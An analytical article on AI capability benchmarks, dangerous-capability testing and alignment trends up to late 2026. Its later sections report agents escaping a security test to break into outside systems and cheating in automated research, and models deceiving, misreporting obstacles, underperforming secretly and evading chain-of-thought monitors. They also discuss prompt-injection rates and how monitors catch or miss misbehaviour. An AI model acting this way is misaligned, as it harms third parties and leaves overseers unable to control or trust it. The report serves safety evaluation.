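ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same kind of grids but rules that take people about five minutes to work out. The best reasoning models scored below 4% at launch. In December, ARC Prize confirmed a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and in July 2026, about 15 and a half months after launch, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. Over that period, the log-odds of the top score rose by at least 0.37 a month, nearly twice the early pace on OSWorld.

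By then ARC-AGI-2 was no longer an untargeted domain. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published ARC-AGI scores with their models in 2025, which is a visible sign of interest. ARC Prize describes a simple way to prepare a model for such a test, even if the test questions themselves are secret:

1. Ask a model to invent more tasks of the same kind.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers with software.
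3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat, up to millions of tasks, until few test questions differ much from something the model has practised.

ARC Prize believes that ARC material got into models' training data, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its main evidence is a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, but correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC's colour code. It must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. This doesn't show that Google trained for the test on purpose, since the public tasks are widely available online.

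ARC-AGI-2 therefore supports the premise that neglected abilities improve quickly once developers work on them, but it is much weaker evidence that models learned to handle unfamiliar problems.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, came out in March 2026. ARC Prize tried to make training on the public examples less useful by making the secret games harder and deliberately different from the 25 public ones. Each game has several levels, and a player gets credit for finishing a level in few moves:

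level score = (moves a typical successful person needed / moves the model needed)²

Scores are capped for models that beat the human figure, and later levels count for more. The test stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves. A model that finished every level just within that limit would score 4%, so a score of a few percent doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't play. The human reference is also demanding. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

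The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recordings of two slightly newer models, which still scored below 0.5%. These models really didn't understand the games. In one game, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its sixth move that one button rotates a container and another pours paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture. In another, it finished the first level in 37 moves with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second level, where the mistake mattered. Both models also repeatedly mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout.

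In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". About eight weeks later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same standard harness. Astra's 99.9%, which many reports compared with the 7.8%, was achieved with the adapter for OpenAI's models, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

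Models that do about equally well on ARC-AGI-2 can differ enormously on ARC-AGI-3. The table gives some of ARC Prize's results for 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
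| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.0% |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mixes results from the two harnesses, so the last column is not a fair ranking. But the choice of harness can hardly explain the whole difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. Skill at the older grid puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee skill at the games. The better models' advantage could come from general ability or from practice on similar games, and outsiders can't tell which.

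### When the score is lower than the ability

The argument's first premise, that models score low, can be misleading. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Claude 2.1's score on a retrieval test from 27% to 98%, and gains from elicitation are often large. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways of improving a finished model, including tools, better prompts, and generating several answers and choosing the best. To compare these, it estimated how much more computing the original training would have needed to raise the score by the same amount. For most techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some more than 20 times. Light further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

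Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Inventors also tend to demonstrate a technique on tasks where it works well, so the gain on a randomly chosen task is probably smaller.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a newer example. OpenAI's staff had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could hardly play simple games. They found two causes in the standard harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from its record of moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

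OpenAI had a motive to publish this, since Claude Opus 5 had taken the record with 30.2% five days earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with that record, but Opus 5's score came from the harder secret games, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better. It still seems fair to count the threefold gain as ability that GPT-5.6 Sol already had, because OpenAI used the same two settings in its ordinary products.

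The discovery also makes ARC Prize's recordings harder to interpret. In these, GPT-5.5 often stated the right idea and then moved to another theory, as one would expect if it lost its reasoning after every move.

But a harness can also contribute ability that the model lacks. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. Developers at Duke University who had seen three of the games built a less extreme harness. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one public game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

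The harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. It has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. This approach would help in many unfamiliar situations, but people wrote the harness for this benchmark. The 99% score is self-reported and covers only the easier public games. The researchers also used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

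According to The Decoder, Chollet responded to OpenAI's result by saying that a harness is unacceptable if it was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He said testers may use general settings that are available to every customer, as long as they report the settings and the cost. The standard harness is still useful because it tests all models under the same conditions. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

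### The objection from generalisation

Chollet would say that a low score in an untargeted domain is informative. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it has. On this definition, the best test of intelligence is a domain that nobody has prepared for, because once a developer trains a model on a domain, the score also reflects the developer's data and work. People with no preparation can work out the ARC-AGI-3 games within minutes, and in March 2026 the leading models could not. Their low scores show that they were worse than people at working out unfamiliar games, even if training would have raised those scores.

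The objection is right that a low score is strong evidence about the model's present ability to generalise. This doesn't contradict the argument from neglect, because the same score hardly changes the estimate of whether the task is durably hard. If we start with a 50% probability that the model handles unfamiliar tasks well, and a low score has a probability of 0.2 if it does and 0.9 if it doesn't (these numbers are also invented), Bayes' rule gives a probability of 18% after a low score.

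Which hypothesis matters depends on how the score will be used. A company that wants to use an agent on its own unusual software next month should care about generalisation, because no developer will train for that software. Someone estimating what models could do in two years if a laboratory trained for the domain should care about durable hardness.

One reply to Chollet is that developers may not need much generalisation. Epoch AI doubts that the number of tasks they can train on is limited in principle, and expects broad improvement to continue as long as developers have the money. But if skills transfer poorly, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Chollet's foundation expects something similar, with automation spreading first to domains where software can check the results and the investment pays off. The two sides disagree more about whether to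 call the result intelligence than about the forecast. On both views, AI would stay weak at tasks that are too rare or too private for anyone to fund training on them.

Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble came from a harness that erased its memory, so critics can also fairly object that its early scores didn't measure only generalisation. But this can't account for most of Astra's lead on the standard harness, where both models worked under the same restriction.

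Astra's result is the strongest evidence that generalisation has improved. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could finish. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games are small and have fixed rules and goals. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge had dismissed any such success in advance, arguing that developers always beat these tests by building large collections of similar games. That may have happened here, but no result could change the mind of someone who puts every high score down to practice and still counts low scores against the model. ARC Prize tests models on secret games unlike the public ones and accepts a good result on them as progress.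 This is reasonable as long as nobody finds signs of ARC-AGI-3 in the training data, as ARC Prize did for the earlier tests.

### Checks before calling an ability absent or near

Before concluding that models lack an ability:

- Find out what the harness gave the model. It should keep the model's reasoning and history, and leave it enough room to finish. A result with the developer's recommended settings is worth looking for.
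- Read a few complete attempts. An answer in the wrong format or a good plan with one slip points to a much smaller problem than the confusion in ARC Prize's recordings.
- Work out what the score would be for a model that does the task slowly or partly, as with the 4% on ARC-AGI-3.
- Check which models the testers used and when. A result from March 2026 would have been badly out of date by September.
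- If nobody has trained for the task, train a small open model on some examples. With clock reading, this quickly showed that practice was missing.

Before concluding that an ability is about to arrive:

- Look for a developer with a reason to work on it, and for signs other than the score that the work has begun.
- Change the names in the problem or make it longer. If the score collapses, as o1-preview's did on the disguised Logistics problems, the ability is narrower than the benchmark suggests.
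- Give most weight to tasks that the developer can't have seen, run with a harness that nobody wrote for the test.
- Ask whether progress would require expensive real-world data, extremely rare failures or resistance to an attacker.
- Estimate how often comparable abilities rose within two years of serious effort, counting the failures, and start from that figure. A low score without effort should move it by only a few points.

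## Low scores on dangerous capabilities

Developers also use low scores to argue that a model is safe to release. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Many of these frameworks set thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

To show that a model is below a threshold, a company usually tests a skill that an attacker would need but that is easier than the attack itself. If the model fails, it presumably can't carry out the attack either. This argument is reasonable for the model the company tested, with the harness and budget it used. It is much weaker for the same model after further training or with better tools, and weaker still for a more capable successor.

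The argument can fail even for the tested model. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. In 2025 several companies could no longer make the argument for biology, because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They therefore released the models with extra safeguards.

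### From no progress to doubling every few months

Some evidence in early 2025 suggested that models had stopped getting better at finding security flaws. The founder of a start-up that used language models to check companies' code reported that replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had helped a great deal. The next two versions of Claude brought only small gains, and no other new model, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, made a significant difference. The models also kept reporting harmless "potential" problems when the start-up had asked only for flaws that an attacker could use.

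The start-up's internal test had begun to saturate after the switch to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may have had little room to show further gains. But the staff also found that newer models didn't help them discover more bugs, which is harder to explain by saturation. The report was probably a fair description of one product at the time.

Measurements by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how quickly such a description can go out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates time horizons for finding and exploiting weaknesses in test systems, using an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the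 horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The human times are less certain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, so the results are comparable but understate what the models can do.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was well above both trends. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, and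 actions that would set off an alarm carried no penalty, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could easily produce a difference between three and six. Still, AISI found the later version stronger overall and warned that abilities can jump without a new model release.

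OpenAI's own risk levels changed quickly too. Under its framework, a model is High in cyber if it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on September 1. The seven months between these decisions are only a rough measure of how fast the ability grew, because the dates show when OpenAI changed its judgement and the February decision was a precaution.

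### A rise without a declared target

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to the model's strength in agentic coding and reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* explains that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find flaws in it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026), the company says the model was not originally trained for security purposes.

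The size of the jump makes this account a little surprising. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack on a test system. With the standard defences switched off, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 of 898 flaws and Mythos Preview on 157, a log-odds gain of 2.5. The log-odds gains between the same two models on ScreenSpot-Pro and on the biology figures in FigQA, both without tools, were each about 1.0.

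The extra 1.5 would count as catch-up under the method used for the other capabilities, and an outsider might well conclude that Anthropic had trained for it. Another explanation is that a working attack requires many correct steps, so a moderate improvement in coding can greatly increase the number of complete successes. Vision tests may also be a poor comparison for an ability that depends on code. Anthropic's wording does not rule out that the coding tasks it used in training included security problems, and nobody outside the company can check whether they did.

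Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploiting flaws. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The evidence is less clear for finding flaws, the skill that mattered to the start-up. Companies recorded many more serious flaws after getting access to Mythos Preview, but they also spent much more on searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked software library, and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's advantage here is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which is what the start-up had found lacking a year earlier.

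If Anthropic's account is right, developers' lack of interest in building a model that can carry out cyberattacks gives little protection, because they were working hard on coding, which uses many of the same skills. A dangerous ability that shares less with their commercial work might improve more slowly. The system card for Mythos Preview also notes that Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release. Anthropic chose to withhold it anyway, largely because of the cyber results.

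### Training a model to be dangerous on purpose

A low score in a domain that developers have not targeted is weak evidence that a task is hard. The most direct way to check is to train a model for the task and test it again. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can retrain such a model and remove its safeguards, so testing only the released version would not have shown the worst case.

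OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using reinforcement learning with web browsing for biology and security exercises for cybersecurity. On OpenAI's tests for severe risks, the retrained versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level in both areas. gpt-oss might have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

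This is much better evidence than a low score without any training, since OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers. But OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, and a failed attempt shows only that this much effort was not enough with 2025 data and methods. Someone could try again with better data and methods, and OpenAI can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

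The experiment also left the model's general ability roughly unchanged, so it estimates what redirected effort would add to that model, but can't predict what a stronger successor would do without such effort. In cyber, the successor turned out to be the larger problem. A developer would have to repeat the experiment for each new generation and protect the resulting model from theft each time.

### A biology trial with mid-2025 models

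Cyber tests can run entirely in software, but a person who wants to make a biological weapon has to do laboratory work. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with such work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models for laboratory tasks that together represented part of the process of making a virus.

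The main result was null. Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the central series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is about four people versus five, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Even if models had doubled the completion rate to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

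The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a considerable benefit.

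AISI's results are more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet. The two findings are compatible, because someone can write a workable plan and still fail to carry it out in the lab.

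The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It can't support the same claim about late-2026 models, which are far more capable. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Results of this kind are soon out of date because the work is slow, with about six months passing between the end of this experiment and its publication.

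Anthropic no longer relies on low ability alone to argue that risk is low. In the Mythos Preview system card, it judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible" because of its safeguards. Such an argument can still hold as models become more capable, but it fails if someone gets around the safeguards.

### Safety margins and regular retesting

A developer can respond to these problems by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level and by testing more often. If an ability's time horizon doubles every d months, the company tests every t months, and a model may jump j months ahead of the trend, the safety margin should be at least

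margin = 2^((t + j) / d)

A company that tests every six months would need a margin of 1.7 with AISI's older doubling time of eight months and no allowance for a jump. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and a jump of seven months, like the one Epoch estimated for Mythos Preview, it would need a margin of 6.8. If the company considered a horizon of eight hours dangerous, it would have to act at nearly five hours in the first case and at about 70 minutes in the second. The calculation is only an illustration, because the seven months come from a different set of benchmarks, but it shows how much the margin depends on the doubling time. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by about 40% within three months.

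If the jump never comes, the larger margin would lead the company to restrict models that were not yet dangerous by its own definition. On trend, models would reach 70 minutes about 13 months before they reached eight hours. With tests every six months, the restrictions would therefore start between seven and 13 months early.

Restrictions also affect people who do useful work. Anthropic says the general version of its next large model, Claude Fable 5, came with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. By October 2026 the company had set up three levels of access so that security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Keeping such a model from defenders would leave more of those flaws for attackers to find.

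How often a model should be tested depends on what can change its abilities. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The version that applied to Mythos Preview required regular risk reports, plus a new discussion when Anthropic released a "significantly more capable" model. This avoids needless work on minor versions, but someone has to judge whether a model is significantly more capable, possibly before running the tests that would show whether it is.

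Testing only before public release may also be too late. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour review first, to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's systems.

The computing for a retest is fairly cheap. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its network simulation. At Anthropic's list prices for Mythos Preview, ten attempts at that limit would cost between $25,000 and $125,000, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. Staff time, delayed releases and trials with human participants probably cost much more.

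Keeping the tests hard enough also takes work, and a company can't keep a model at a fixed distance from a threshold if its test no longer measures that distance. Mythos Preview solved every problem Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a set of security exercises, and Anthropic says the model saturated nearly all of the company's cyber tests. Even with the token limit, it always completed AISI's six longest tasks. Without the limit, its success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

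## Whether alignment properties improve quickly when developers give them priority

Developers who release a model with dangerous abilities rely on safeguards, including the model's own behaviour. Alignment is how well a model behaves as its developer and users intend. If alignment can catch up as quickly as computer use did, developers could neglect it for a while and repair it later without losing much. The record up to December 2026 is mixed. Developers greatly reduced several kinds of misbehaviour within months, but agents broke into outside computer systems, and OpenAI's newest models became harder to monitor.

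### Five properties and how to test them

Most alignment tests create an opportunity to misbehave and count how often the model takes it.

- *Not flattering users.* Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. In a typical test, the user states a false belief, and testers count how often the model gives in.
- *Not deceiving.* Testers set a task that the model can't finish, or switch off a tool it needs, and compare its final report with what it did.
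- *Staying within authorised scope.* The agent meets a refusal or a warning, or finds an off-limits shortcut, and testers see whether it goes ahead anyway.
- *Resisting injected instructions.* A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Testers count the attacks that succeed.
- *Reasoning that can be monitored.* Recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A second model, the monitor, reads it and judges whether the first one misbehaved.

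For the last property, OpenAI uses a score based on two rates:

score = share of misbehaviour the monitor catches × share of innocent runs it clears

A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of innocent runs scores 0.72. One that raises the alarm every time scores 0.

Developers can train for the first four properties much as they train for any skill, by creating situations, scoring the behaviour and rewarding the better attempts. Monitorability is harder to train this way. The obvious method is to reward reasoning that looks innocent, but the model may then learn to leave out the incriminating parts, which could raise its score while destroying its monitorability.

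### Sycophancy after the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings.

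GPT-5, released that August, is better evidence that training can reduce sycophancy than the return to an older version. OpenAI's pre-release checks had not tested for sycophancy before the failed update, so the property had been neglected. The company then built such tests and trained GPT-5 on examples that usually produce too much agreement. It reported that GPT-5 gave less than half as many sycophantic replies as GPT-4o. That looks like catch-up, although OpenAI wrote both the test and the training examples.

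### Ten failures and 48 hours of automated research

The fastest gains come from an experiment at Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included sycophancy, deception, prompt injection and reward hacking. The agents worked on small open models with two to seven billion parameters:

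1. Four agents surveyed the research on the failure.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The small model trained for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored it and posted the result where all five agents could read it. The agents then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

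The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 20% on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is 50%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero.

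The agents improved the models on all ten failures, with little loss on three tests of general ability. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Models trained with the best methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, the methods reduced misbehaviour in Petri, a tool in which one model plays the users and tries to provoke another over several turns.

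The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raises it somewhat, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

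Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached a Petri score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The experiment targeted the same Petri score it used as the test, and that score covered only the ten chosen failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of the training.

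*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described a similar system in March. An agent carried out safety training with little human help, which reduced sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules).

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for two large commercial models. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra ran from the choice of pretraining data to the scoring in reinforcement learning. The table gives their failure rates and, where neither rate is zero, the gain in the log-odds of behaving well.

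| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% | – |
| Tried to get round a warning | 64% | 19% | 2.0 |
| Attacked an off-limits system | 55.4% | 0% | – |
| Obeyed instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | – |
| Unintended outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% | 1.9 |
| Same tasks, with rules on when to ask | 8.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
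| Serious flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 0.8 |

OpenAI designed most of these tests to provoke failures. In the third, for example, the agent had to solve extremely hard hacking exercises, and OpenAI had planted an easier answer in a neighbouring system that the agent had no permission to attack. The test in the last row is closer to normal use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the final turn with simulated tools. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

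The first two rows are the best evidence that good behaviour carried over to new situations, because OpenAI wrote those tests after Astra's training had ended. The gains are similar in size to Astra's gains in ability. Between the same two models, the log-odds rose by 1.3 on ScreenSpot-Pro and by 2.2 on the longest MRCR inputs. By the method used for other capabilities, there is therefore no clear extra gain to attribute to alignment training. But that method assumes that general improvement raises every score. A more capable agent may be better at getting round restrictions, in which case alignment training did more than the comparison suggests.

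Outside tests were less reassuring. AISI simulated difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by inventing identities to get malicious code into someone else's software. It attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Everything was simulated, and Astra often noted that it might be, which makes the result harder to interpret.

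TNW later reported AISI figures that point the opposite way from OpenAI's table. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Astra is much better at hacking, so it may have completed more of the attacks it started, though that would make little difference to the owner of the software under attack.

### Injected instructions

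Defences against attacks on image classifiers improved slowly because the attacker could adapt. Prompt injection is a similar problem, but defences against it have improved faster. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside material, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra.

The security company Gray Swan tested the models with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of only 3.5. Astra may be better at resisting the kind of attacker it trained against than other kinds, though the two sets of attacks also differ in difficulty.

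A low average attack success rate is not enough when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

Two generations are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models saturated them, which makes it harder to track progress since earlier models.

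### Agents outside their authorised scope

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* also lists break-ins at Australia's public health insurance system, a service for Ruby programmers and a German coding forum. OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images on photo-sharing sites.

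These incidents show that alignment training had left serious failures in place and that testing had missed some of them. They don't show that agents became more likely to leave their scope, because developers also ran far more agents than before, gave them harder tasks and searched old records for problems. Anthropic, whose models also breached outside organisations during security tests, wrote that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which a security exercise has no permitted solution. It also found that biased reasoning had decreased over successive models, which it attributes to newer training environments.

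GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an alignment property getting worse as a model improved. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without authorisation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance the two. Persistence helps an agent get past software bugs, but it is dangerous if the agent also pushes past security rules, which can look like bugs to an agent working on a task.

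OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI therefore seems to have reversed most of the decline in about two months, without improving much on September's level.

### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

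Among alignment properties, monitorability has benefited least from developers' attention. In a paper they co-wrote in mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, as Gizmodo notes. OpenAI still describes monitorability as a core goal, but GPT-6 Astra scored lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths.

Most of the decline comes from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. Astra can do more without written reasoning, and OpenAI cites tests by AISI suggesting that the time horizon for such tasks may have grown about tenfold. The gap mostly closes when the chains of thought are longer, but in some tests the reasoning still left out what had influenced the answer. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of that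 opinion.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI asked the models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then gave the correct answer. A model that can do this on request could in principle also do it to hide something.

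OpenAI doesn't know what caused the greater control, which grew during reinforcement learning. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning, and it doubts that the model's architecture is the explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which reuse the same layers and can do more of their work without text. Several outside experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

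Astra's actions remain visible. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that saw both reasoning and actions missed almost nothing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI built that system knowing what had happened, so the replay is an easy test. But the system also caught a new incident within 15 minutes in September, when a model in training reached the live internet.

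Monitoring actions works less well when the misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. A model that deliberately does poor safety research or fails a test takes the same actions as one that can't do better. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform secretly, the model could do so without alerting monitors built to detect this. According to passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

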